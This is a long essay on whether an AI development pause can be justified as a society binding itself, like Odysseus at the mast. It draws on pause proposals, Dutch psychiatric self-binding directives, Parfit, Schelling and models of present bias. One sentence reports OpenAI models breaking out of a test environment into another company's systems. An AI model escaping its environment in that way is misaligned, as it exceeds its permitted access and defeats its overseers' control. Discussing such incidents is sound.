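# AI pauses as collective self-binding: precommitment, Ulysses contracts and later majorities

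## What a Ulysses contract is and what an AI pause would be

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person who expects to want the wrong thing later tells other people to hold them to what they want now. It is named after Ulysses, the Latin name for the Greek hero Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing and still sail past them. Political theorists have applied the idea to constitutions, which make some decisions hard for later legislatures to change. Spinoza applied it to kings who tell their judges to uphold the law even against the kings' own later commands.

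An AI pause is a binding halt or cap on developing AI beyond a stated level, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. People usually argue for a pause on the grounds that AI is dangerous. Another argument depends on who would be restricting whom. If a society adopts a pause because it distrusts its own later eagerness, it seems to be restricting itself rather than being restricted by someone else for its own good. This causes no trouble while most people still want the pause. The difficulty arises if a majority at a later date (the later majority) wants to lift the restriction that an earlier one (the binding majority) adopted. Does the restriction stay legitimate once the later majority exists, and if so, for how long?

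### The Sirens episode

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's translation, 1919), the goddess Circe warns Odysseus about the dangers on his way home. The first is the Sirens. No man who sails up to them unawares and hears their song gets home. Circe tells Odysseus to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew must first tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they must add more ropes.

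Odysseus repeats this to his men before the island comes into view. Then the wind drops. He cuts up a cake of wax, kneads it soft and plugs their ears with it, and they tie him up and start to row. The Sirens promise knowledge. They say they know everything that happened at Troy and everything that happens on earth, and that a man who listens will leave wiser. Odysseus wants to stay and signals with his eyebrows for the crew to untie him. Two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tie him tighter. When the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and free him.

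The argument about AI depends on several parts of this story. Odysseus makes his decision before he can hear the Sirens, knowing what the temptation will be and expecting to give in to it. The ropes are strong enough to hold him. The crew's instructions cover the exact case that arises, so when he pleads for release they have a reason to tighten the knots rather than reconsider. The binding is also temporary, because he needs it only until the ship has passed the island.

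Two details fit less neatly. First, in Homer's version of his speech to the crew, Odysseus never says when to untie him. He doesn't need to, because anybody can see when a ship has passed an island, but few dangers end so clearly. Second, Odysseus chooses the ropes for himself, but he puts the wax in other men's ears. He does tell them why, saying it is not right for only one or two to know what Circe foretold. Yet soon afterward he keeps quiet about Scylla, the monster that will eat some of them, because he fears they would stop rowing. Since the captain restricts his crew as well as himself, and tells them only part of what he knows, the story is a much better model of one person binding himself than of a group doing so.

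### Precommitment, and what it is not

Odysseus practises precommitment, which means that an agent foresees a choice it might make later and acts now to make that choice impossible, harder or slower. This need not involve anybody else. Seneca, in *On Anger*, relates that Julius Caesar found letters to his defeated rival Pompey from men who seemed to have been neutral or on Pompey's side, and burned them so that he would have no occasion for anger. Burning them was irreversible, so Caesar needed nobody to hold him to his decision. Seneca also mentions people who cannot hold their drink and tell their servants to take them away from the party. These drinkers have made a Ulysses contract, the kind of precommitment in which someone else has instructions to hold the agent to the earlier decision even if the agent later objects.

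A plan is weaker than a promise or a Ulysses contract. If Odysseus had only planned to sail past the island, he could have dropped the plan without penalty as soon as he heard the Sirens. A promise creates an obligation to another person, who can waive it. Those who enforce a Ulysses contract must instead refuse when the person they serve asks to be released.

Threats are easier to confuse with precommitment because they can use the same devices. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling studied how a party to a conflict can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it cannot retreat, which may deter an attack. The act is meant to influence the enemy, so it fails if the enemy doesn't know about it. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) distinguishes this strategic precommitment from the nonstrategic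 kind, where the agent's only opponent is a later version of itself. Ulysses' ropes were nonstrategic because they would have held him whether or not the Sirens noticed them.

Someone else can also impose a ban. Suppose the crew had heard Circe's warning themselves and had tied up a protesting Odysseus on their own initiative. The restraint would be the same, and the crew might well be right. But they would be acting on their judgement against his, and any defence of what they did would have to begin by acknowledging that.

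A restriction on AI could be several of these things at once. If the United States and China each accept a limit so that the other will accept it too, the limit works by influencing the other country, as Schelling described, and neither country has to distrust itself. The self-binding defence covers only the part of the restriction that a society would want even with no rival to influence, because it fears what it will choose later.

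### Who has asked for a pause

The first widely known request came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Thousands of people signed. But *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten of a debate about pausing, reports that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month version. Most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Computer hardware would also keep improving during the pause, so AI might jump ahead when it ended. This would be like the crew untying Odysseus with the island still ahead of him. The letter was also only a request, which companies were free to ignore.

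The debaters' alternatives differed mainly in when a pause should begin and end. Some wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous and then pause for as long as the leading developers could without losing their lead. Others wanted to pause until a regulator was in place, and a few wanted a complete stop that might last decades.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, makes a demand of this open-ended kind. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. Its single sentence specifies what would be prohibited and when the prohibition could end, but includes no device for making it binding.

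Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to supply the binding device in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would mainly limit training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. This ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 top-grade AI chips (H100s, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) would have to keep them in monitored facilities, and the coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing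 AI systems.

Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Of all the proposals, theirs comes closest to having every part of the Odysseus story, with inspectors in the role of the crew. But it binds its two leading members, the United States and China, less tightly than everyone else, because they could help loosen their own limits. They would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, the council could adjust the thresholds, and the design deliberately keeps down the number of parties that must consent to a change.

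In 2026 people inside the AI companies began calling for a slowdown, though mostly not for a stop. At the end of July more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", the frontier being the most advanced AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a later slowdown would need, and left open whether anyone would be bound by them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to go further and immediately negotiate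 a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed the July statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must now improve their models more slowly. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even the full plan would not be a pause unless the agreed limits amounted to a binding cap.

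In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed, among other things, that the law make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him there as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and adding that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. On the definitions above, this is a plan, because nothing in it makes it harder for Anthropic to carry on.

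Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. This is Schelling's use of a commitment, to influence what another party does. Lifland's group would resume development slowly if negotiations failed. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban would have no planned end, unlike Ulysses' restraint, which was meant to last only until his ship had passed the Sirens.

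### The argument in five premises

None of these proposals depends on the comparison with Ulysses, and most of their supporters don't use it. In *Humanity Needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, a short undated post on the forum LessWrong, Egger compares AI, with its extraordinary rewards and existential risk, to the Sirens' song. He argues that people should stop debating whether the song is lovely or deadly and ask how to bind themselves while they still can. He wants to hear the song without hitting the rocks, rather than silence it. One response raises the question of what happens if Ulysses, once untied, orders the ship back or hires a new crew of ignorant sailors to take him there. Another refers to the children's story in which Frog puts the cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can open the box.

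The post offers a picture and not an argument. Turned into an argument, it runs as follows.

1. Society now judges, soberly, that it should not develop AI past a certain line.
2. It can foresee that it will be tempted to cross that line later, against this judgement.
3. A device exists that will hold when the temptation comes.
4. The people who do the binding and the people under the restriction are the same.
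5. Where the earlier and the later judgement conflict, the earlier one has the better claim to be the society's own.

Therefore, whoever enforces the restriction against a later majority is carrying out the society's will and not overriding it.

A pause that most voters currently support can be justified without a theory of self-binding, because governments routinely stop some people from endangering others. The self-binding argument is needed only when a later majority wants to lift the pause and someone proposes keeping it anyway.

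Evidence about chips, inspectors and courts can help show whether a device will hold. But evidence about AI cannot settle whether a society persists as one agent from one majority to the next (premise 4), or which of two conflicting majorities speaks for it (premise 5). Someone could therefore agree with Scher and colleagues about the danger and still reject the conclusion by rejecting premise 4 or 5.

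Premise 1 also makes two claims that can be questioned, that society has reached a judgement and that the judgement is sober. The evidence for the first claim is the signatures and polling by the Future of Life Institute. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported that the public generally agreed with the superintelligence statement when polled. But the institute also organised the statement, and agreeing with a sentence is much less than enacting a treaty. The second claim matters because Elster describes the traditional view of precommitment as a decision made calmly to forestall decisions made in passion. The July 2026 statement came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Nolan reports that the incident caused widespread alarm in the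 industry. Alarm may be the right reaction, but it is not obviously a calm one, and a society that binds itself when frightened may be wiser when it later asks to be released.

The words "against this judgement" in premise 2 matter just as much. If people later want to cross the line because researchers have found out how to build superintelligence safely, they are responding to new knowledge rather than temptation, and holding them to the old decision would serve nobody's will. The crew never faced this problem, since nothing Odysseus heard in the song could have made the rocks safe.

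If all five premises held, the argument would answer the complaint that a pause is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people against their will for their own good. A later majority might fairly make that complaint. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and people who are ill will want to know who decided that they should wait. On the self-binding account, they decided it themselves. When Perimedes and Eurylochus tighten the ropes, they are following Odysseus's own judgement of what is good for him. A sailor who felt sorry for him and cut him loose would be replacing that judgement with his own. This answer depends entirely on premises 4 and 5. If the people asking to be released never gave the order, or if their present judgement has as good a claim to be the society's own as the earlier one, then the officials enforcing the pause are overruling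 them. The officials may still have good reasons for the pause, but they cannot claim to be carrying out the will of the people they are restraining.

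## Ulysses contracts made by one person

The claim that enforcers are only carrying out someone's own will is easiest to test on a single person. Hardly anyone doubts that the patient in the hospital bed is the same person who signed the form last year, though people may doubt that a society stays the same agent from one majority to the next. Premise 4 is therefore about as secure here as it can be, and the remaining question is premise 5, that the earlier judgement has the better claim.

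Some psychiatric patients give orders like those of Odysseus. In a self-binding directive, a person with a recurring mental illness agrees, while well, to compulsory treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. Advocates have promoted these directives since the 1970s, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). They suit illnesses such as bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of depression or mania and recover in between. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed a Dutch psychologist who had treated one such patient. The longer this woman went without medication during an episode, the longer she took to recover, and the delay could double her time in hospital. She wrote in her directive that she wanted medication as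 soon as possible, and the psychologist said that it worked.

### How the Dutch law works

The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law provides for these directives. Dutch law has done so since 2008, and the current rules took effect in 2020 with the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), which allows compulsory mental health care as a last resort.

A patient must be at least 16 to sign the directive. According to a leaflet from GGZ Oost Brabant, a Dutch mental health provider, an independent expert must also establish that the patient understands the directive and can foresee its consequences. The patient then draws it up with the clinician responsible for their care. This gives the patient medical advice, but it also lets other people put their own wishes into the document. The psychologist in the Dutch study mentioned a woman with an intellectual disability, and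 thought that her partner and the professionals each had a duty to check the other's influence on what she signed.

The directive has to cover the later episode in some detail. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in a three-country comparison also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, list what Dutch law requires: the circumstances that trigger compulsory care, the treatments the patient agrees to, a maximum duration and the conditions for stopping. Some triggers, such as a patient stopping her medication, are easier to recognise than others. One service user told van Melle and colleagues that her directive allows for "a bit of excitement", and that with her illness it is hard to tell when excitement has become the beginning of mania. Another said that her sister had noticed her getting ill and phoned staff, who replied that they had seen her the day before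 and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

A judge has to authorise the treatment. Under the general rules set out in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025), the judge checks that the patient has a mental disorder, that the disorder creates a risk of harm to the patient or others, and that the proposed care is proportionate, with no voluntary alternative left. A directive lets treatment start earlier. A psychiatrist in the Dutch interviews had a patient whom nobody could stop once the danger became real, so the patient's directive described an earlier point, when he would not yet meet the ordinary test of harm.

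In that early period, only the directive can authorize treatment that the patient refuses. Once a patient is plainly dangerous, a judge can order treatment whatever the patient wrote when well. But the earlier doctors step in, the more likely it is that the patient can still think clearly. Gergel and colleagues identify this as the main worry about directives, because there is no widely accepted way to confirm that a patient has lost capacity (the ability to decide about treatment) when others act on the directive early.

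The patient cannot withdraw a self-binding directive during the kind of episode it was written for. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, treat this as the feature that separates self-binding directives from ordinary advance directives. The patient can revise the directive between episodes. One Dutch service user said she learned more each time she fell ill and put what she had learned into the next version.

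Authorisation can take more than four weeks, according to Scholten and colleagues, but an episode can develop within days. Van Melle and colleagues favour a quicker route, in which the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and rules within 24 hours. Leaving the decision to the psychiatrist would be quicker still, but then the person who wants to give the treatment would also decide that the patient's refusal doesn't count.

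### What service users think

Gergel and colleagues asked people with bipolar disorder whether a person's care plan should hold even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. The charity Bipolar UK sent the questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017, and 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis gave usable replies. Of these, about 77 per cent said definitely or probably yes, and 10 per cent said definitely or probably no.

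The researchers then analysed 565 written explanations, 463 of them from people who supported the directives. Of these supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking, and only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. Supporters therefore typically argued that they can't decide properly when ill, rather than that treatment would make them better off.

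The 77 per cent is not a reliable measure of opinion among people with bipolar disorder in general. Fewer than 6 per cent of those on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The reasons people gave are better evidence than the percentage. Of the supporters who explained their answer, 36 per cent had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 per cent of those who rejected the directives, so many supporters knew from experience what they were asking for.

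Of the 65 people who explained why they rejected Ulysses contracts, 26 believed their thinking remained valid when they were unwell. One of them enjoyed being manic, felt happy and productive, and got important things done that would be impossible in hospital. This respondent did the most damage when severely depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of the mania too. The respondent seems to understand the illness well and to disagree with psychiatrists about what is good in it.

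Most respondents on both sides assumed that doctors would act on a directive only after the patient had lost capacity. Scholars have proposed other models, including one in which the directive would apply whether or not the patient could still decide, and another in which the patient's long-term values would take priority over the values they hold when ill. Gergel and colleagues point out that their respondents' answers do not fit these models. The support they found is therefore not evidence of support for overruling a person who can still decide.

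Between February 2020 and October 2021, Van Melle and colleagues interviewed 21 people with direct experience of binding directives: seven service users who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of the service users and professionals thought the main benefit was more autonomy for the patient. Their complaints were about how directives worked in practice. Directives went out of date, and in one case the hospital ward learned a week after admission that the patient had asked for immediate medication. One man had asked for a drug that doctors normally give to treat the side effects of antipsychotics, instead of an antipsychotic, and was bitter when they didn't provide it. They had probably concluded that professional standards ruled it out.

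The interviewees did not object that a directive leaves no room for a change of mind, so van Melle and colleagues suggest that this objection does not apply in practice. That conclusion is too strong, because they recruited only service users who had a directive, through professionals who worked with such people, and they acknowledge that this probably favoured supporters. People who had changed their minds about being bound were unlikely to be in the sample.

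### Parfit's Russian nobleman

In all these cases an illness explains why the patient wants release, but Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case without illness. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

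Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, and with Odysseus at the mast. Addiction or extraordinary temptation clouds their judgement, so the friend and the crew can refuse their later requests without denying that the same man is asking. When nothing clouds a person's judgement, Parfit observes, most people think that person can always waive a promise made to them, whatever the promise says. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, and then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

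If the wife accepts all this, she has only two grounds for keeping her promise. She could decide that her husband's change of mind shows that he can no longer judge well, but Parfit stipulates that she doesn't think this. Or she could decide that, in some sense, he is not the man to whom she made the promise. Parfit's theory of personal identity allows this, because on his view a person's survival over time involves nothing beyond physical and psychological continuity, and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, can weaken over the years. When they become weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife's promise is then like a promise to a now-dead friend to look after his children, because nobody is left who could release her from it.

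The young man has a case even without this theory. He foresaw this change and gave instructions for it. If he can't bind himself against it, he can't fully commit to anything that outlasts his present convictions. His wife would also be breaking her word to someone who trusted her with what he cared about most.

The older man also has a good case, and Bagchi (2018) provides much of it in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*. People keep thinking after they make a commitment, and sometimes they revise the values behind it. Holding them to it favours their older values over their updated ones. Bagchi grants that people also break promises out of weakness or self-interest, but she points out that a considered change of mind can look like fickleness to others, who see only the new behaviour and not the reasons that had been building up for years. She concludes that a liberal state should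 not enforce promises for their own sake, because it would then be taking sides between people who value constancy and people who value growth.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, finds a more damaging problem in the case for the young man. If the middle-aged husband really is a different self, then the young man was signing away somebody else's inheritance, and on Parfit's own account it is at least doubtful that one self can bind another by a promise. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years as well, so she may no longer be bound either. The husband has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so Beck argues that he should keep some of his right to release her.

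A defender of the wife can reply that her promise binds only her, not her husband, and that she is only declining to help him. This explains why she might owe the young man her refusal, but not why the young man was entitled to dispose of the land in the first place.

Beck's objection is that the two main premises of the self-binding defence conflict. The arrangement counts as self-binding (premise 4) only if the two men are the same person. But if they are, and he is of sound mind, he can release her. To stop him from doing so, she has to treat them as different people, in which case one man has bound another rather than himself.

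In a reversed version of the story, a young heir who despises the peasants signs a document that will evict them all when he inherits, makes his wife promise never to revoke it, and becomes a socialist at forty. Few people would want her to keep that promise. If the wife's refusal seems noble in the original story, that may be largely because readers prefer the politics of the man's younger self, and not because that self came first.

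### When both selves are lucid

Schelling came to suspect that it is a mistake to ask which man is the real one, as the wife in Parfit's example has to. In the lectures published as *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he described people who act as if two selves took turns in command, one setting the alarm clock and the other refusing to get up. People who plan ahead normally want to satisfy their later preferences, so someone who expects to want a film tonight books a hotel room with a television. A self-binder who expects to want the film pays extra for a room without a television.

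If such a person asks for help in advance and then asks the helper to stop, which request should the helper follow? Under American law, as Schelling described it, the later request mostly prevailed. Nobody could check in to a weight-loss resort and legally bind the management to keep them there. A vow to oneself had no legal force, because a contract needs a second party. Schelling thought this might be a gap in the law, and he noted one proposal to fill part of it by letting patients authorise a psychiatrist to commit them. The Netherlands adopted roughly this arrangement 26 years later.

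Schelling's hardest example is Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has torn off Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab pleads with them to stop. Parfit lists extreme pain among the things that cloud judgement, but Ahab starts pleading before the iron touches him, and Schelling insists that he knows exactly what is at stake at that point.

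Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to wonder what the thanks would prove, since they would come from a man who had survived and no longer faced the iron. If his other leg turned out to be infected too, he might want to take them back. Schelling decided that he could not weigh an hour of agony against a life, and that he was simply taking sides when he backed the Ahab who wants to live. The same doubt applies to anyone who thinks about these questions in comfort. As he writes about the alarm clock, "I write only when I am awake". Gergel and colleagues' survey has this limitation too, if most people answered it while they were well.

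Schelling attributes to Jon Elster one way to choose between the selves, which is to treat the self that plans ahead and tries to restrain the other as the authentic one. This works for the drinker, who makes arrangements in the morning and thinks only about the next glass at night. It fails for the Russian because his middle-aged self can plan as well as the young one could, and might have hired a lawyer to protect the estate if the document had left a loophole.

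Schelling suggests that both selves may be authentic. He imagines a patient who begs to die each night and at midday is glad that nobody listened. If both selves are authentic, the people at the bedside have to decide what is fair to both instead of which one is genuine. On this view, the wife might do best to let the peasants have half the land. But she would then be an arbitrator, and couldn't also claim to be merely carrying out the owner's will. In the self-binding argument, those who enforce a pause are supposed to be merely carrying out the will of those they bind.

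The law on psychiatric directives gives some reason to suspect that officials take sides in this way. Dutch patients have been able to refuse treatments in advance since 1995. But *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) explains that doctors can override such a refusal if the patient's mental disorder creates a risk of serious harm and the legal criteria for compulsory care are met. So a patient's earlier request for treatment can prevail over later objections, while an earlier refusal can be overridden. There may be good medical reasons for this, but respect for the earlier self cannot be the only reason.

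Schelling favoured cautious experiments with legally enforcing people's vows to themselves, rather than general enforcement, and expected that it might take generations to work out a reasonable legal philosophy. He worried that the wrong self might bind the other first, as if Mr Hyde legally obliged Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Circumstances might also change. A man who has arranged to pay a fine whenever he smokes might learn that he is terminally ill and may as well enjoy smoking. And people may agree to restraints under pressure. For example, a judge in Los Angeles offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of prison if she had herself sterilised.

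### Five conditions

The psychiatric cases, and the objections to extending them, support five conditions for holding a person to an earlier decision against their present wishes:

- Competence at signing: the person understood what they were agreeing to, and nobody pressured them into it.
- Impairment at the later time: when the person asks for release, something has damaged their ability to decide. Wanting something different is not enough.
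- Specific instructions: the person stated what should happen and when, so that the enforcers don't have to fill the gaps with their own preferences.
- An independent judge of impairment: somebody other than the people who want to impose the restraint decides whether the person has lost the ability to decide.
- An end point: the restraint stops at a stated time or on recovery, and the person can then reconsider the whole arrangement.

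A well-drafted Dutch directive can meet all five conditions, although acting early makes it less clear that the impairment condition is met. The nobleman meets the conditions on competence and specific instructions. His gift has no end point, and his wife is hardly independent, because she loves his younger self. He could have fixed both faults by lending the land for ten years and naming a magistrate in her place. But no drafting could meet the impairment condition, because the older man's mind is not impaired.

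The young man tries to avoid this problem by calling his later self corrupted, but describing the loss of his socialist ideals that way only restates his side of the disagreement. If a change of values counted as impairment, any request for release based on such a change would be evidence against granting it, and the magistrate could examine only whether the husband still agreed with his younger self.

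The impairment condition gives the psychiatric patient's earlier judgement its better claim. Because illness has damaged her ability to decide by any values, her doctors can prefer what she wrote last year to what she says today without ranking one set of values above another. That reason does not apply when people have come to value different things and can still think clearly, and the fact that a judgement came first does not replace it. The wife may still be right to refuse, perhaps because the peasants have a better claim to the land than any landlord. But then she is acting for the peasants against her husband's wishes, and she owes him a justification that does not depend on his having once agreed. Officials who refused to lift an AI pause would owe the same justification to people who asked them to lift it because they had come to care more about cures than about caution.

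## Why a society might expect to be tempted

A patient with bipolar disorder can foresee her next refusal of treatment because she has been through earlier episodes. No society has built superintelligence and regretted it, so premise 2, that a society can foresee being tempted to cross the line against its own judgement, needs other support. Economists have found several reasons why a person or group might reverse a plan without falling ill or learning anything new. But companies and governments also have motives for haste other than temptation, and these may explain most of the pressure to build AI quickly.

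### Present bias

Suppose a society will be able to launch a risky AI system in year 1. The launch would bring a gain of 60 that year and an expected loss of 100 in year 2. Suppose also that the society counts everything after the present at half its value. In year 0, the gain and the loss are both in the future, so the launch is worth 0.5 × (60 − 100) = −20, and the society decides against it. In year 1, the gain is immediate and counts in full, while the loss still counts at half, so the launch is worth 60 − 50 = +10.

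The system and the risk have not changed in the meantime. If the society foresees the reversal, it has a reason in year 0 to make the launch impossible, and it should be willing to give up as much as 20 to do so.

Economists call this the beta-delta model. An agent values a series of benefits u, starting now, as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

δ is ordinary discounting, which shrinks a benefit by the same proportion for each year of delay. β applies once, to everything that is not happening now. In the example, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. An agent whose β is 1 may be very impatient, but it never reverses a plan just because the date has arrived. An agent whose β is below 1 has present bias, which means it is patient about distant choices but becomes impatient when one of the options is available immediately. The economists Jackson and Yariv trace this description to Robert Strotz in 1955.

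Present bias supports only half of premise 2, because the society must also know that it is present-biased. A society that wrongly expects to keep to its plan will see no need to bind itself.

In the example, the society reverses its decision only if β is below 0.6. At 0.9, the launch would still look bad in year 1 (60 − 90 = −30), and a launch with a loss of 100 could tempt the society only if it gained between 90 and 100. At 0.3, any gain between 30 and 100 would be enough. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when the consequence of a decision was certain as well as immediate. AI may be close to that case, since the profits from a launch come soon and are fairly certain. But the finding is about individuals, and a country's β could be quite different.

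### Groups that reverse when no member does

A group can be inconsistent over time even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose two people share whatever they receive and decide by averaging their valuations. One discounts each year of delay by a factor of 0.5, so 10 next year is worth 5 to him today. The other uses a factor of 0.9. If they can have 10 now or 14 next year, the group values the 14 at 9.8 and takes the 10. If they can have 10 in one year or 14 in two, it values the 10 at 7.0 and the 14 at 7.42, so it plans to wait. But after a year it faces the first choice again and takes the 10.

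He wants the 10 throughout and she wants the 14, but the strength of their preferences changes. When the 10 is available at once, he prefers it by 3 units and she prefers the 14 by 2.6, so he prevails. A year earlier, his preference is half as strong (1.5), while hers is only a tenth weaker (2.34), so she prevails.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv proved that the trouble is not specific to averaging. They assume that the members are choosing one series of benefits for the whole group, that each member discounts at a constant rate, and that at least two of these rates differ. Their two main requirements for combining the members' preferences are that the group must prefer one plan to another whenever all the members do, and that it must rank plans in the same order however far in the future the plans begin. Leaving aside some technical conditions, the only method that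 meets both requirements is to adopt one member's discount rate and ignore everyone who discounts differently.

Using the members' average discount factor does not solve the problem, because the group could then reject a plan that every member prefers. Jackson and Yariv show this by imagining one member who cares only about this year and another who cares equally about every year. Suppose the group expects 10 in each of three years and could have 11, 4 and 16 instead. The first member gains 1 this year and the second gains 1 in total, so both want the change. A group that used their average factor of 0.5 would reject it, because it would value the new plan at 17 and the old one at 17.5.

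Democracies, however, mostly decide by voting, and voting changes the result. Each member of the first pair ranks the 10 and the 14 the same way at any distance, so a vote between those two options would come out the same every year, however many such people took part. With more than two options, majority preferences can form a cycle. If the last example also includes a third voter with a discount factor of 0.5 and a third plan that pays 12, 4 and 13, one majority prefers the second plan to the first, another prefers the third to the second, and another prefers the first to the third. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles are hard to avoid unless a majority shares one discount rate. A later majority for lifting a pause could therefore result from the order in which a legislature considers its options, even if no voter has been tempted.

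The averaging result applies better to decisions that people reach by bargaining, where those who care most press hardest. But even there it supports the self-binding argument less than it seems to. If the two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, the group would value the AI launch at −9.5 in year 0 and at +5 in year 1, so it would want to bind itself in year 0. Yet the impatient member favoured the launch in both years, so from his side, the patient member imposed the binding on him while her view carried more weight.

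He may also have good reasons for his impatience. Jackson and Yariv mention life expectancy as one reason discount factors differ. Someone who will die this year without a new drug has little reason to give weight to a loss in year 2. If they campaign for the launch, they are not yielding to temptation, because they never judged the launch to be wrong.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem assumes not only consistency but also that the group gives its members the same relative weights every year. If the impatient member's weight in the first example fell from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent after a year, the group would value the 14 at 10.6 and would keep waiting. Millner and Heal give the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune in equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent much of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who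 still weighed the sisters equally would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would think unfair. Ada has already benefited from her impatience, so it seems right to give her less weight in dividing what remains.

But Millner and Heal grant that constant weights are a plausible description when different people decide at different times. In their example, the citizens alive in each period decide how much of a nation's newly found oil to extract. Each new group weighs the opinions of its own members and has no reason to give less weight to the impatient ones because of what their predecessors enjoyed. Successive legislatures are more like the oil case than the twins.

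The experimental evidence is mixed. Jackson and Yariv's *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) reports an experiment in which 60 people made 38 choices on behalf of others. One choice was between paying two people 105 each and paying them 32 and 144. These amounts were what an early prize and a larger, later one would be worth to people with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. Another choice, between paying them 21 and 95 and paying them 6 and 130, represented the same two prizes, each delayed by one period. The early prize has the larger total in the first choice (210 against 176), and the later prize has the larger total in the second (136 against 116). More than a third of the subjects switched from the early prize to the later one, choosing the larger total each time. Across all the choices of this kind, three quarters of the subjects showed present bias and only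 one subject was consistent.

But these subjects were dividing money among other people, so they did not have to wait for a reward or see one come within reach. Someone who simply preferred the larger total would have switched for reasons unrelated to time. Millner and Heal add that the subjects never revisited a choice after the first period had passed, so the experiment could not have shown anyone abandoning a plan.

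Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, recruited the same 60 subjects in Rennes for three sessions, four weeks apart. The subjects chose between earlier and later payments, both alone and in 12 groups of five. Each group held four straw polls before a majority vote. About 83 per cent of the groups were patient, compared with 30 per cent of the individuals. The groups also kept to their plans, while individuals did so less reliably. On average, the individuals' only statistically significant departure was the opposite of present bias, as they were slightly more patient when the date arrived than they had been in advance.

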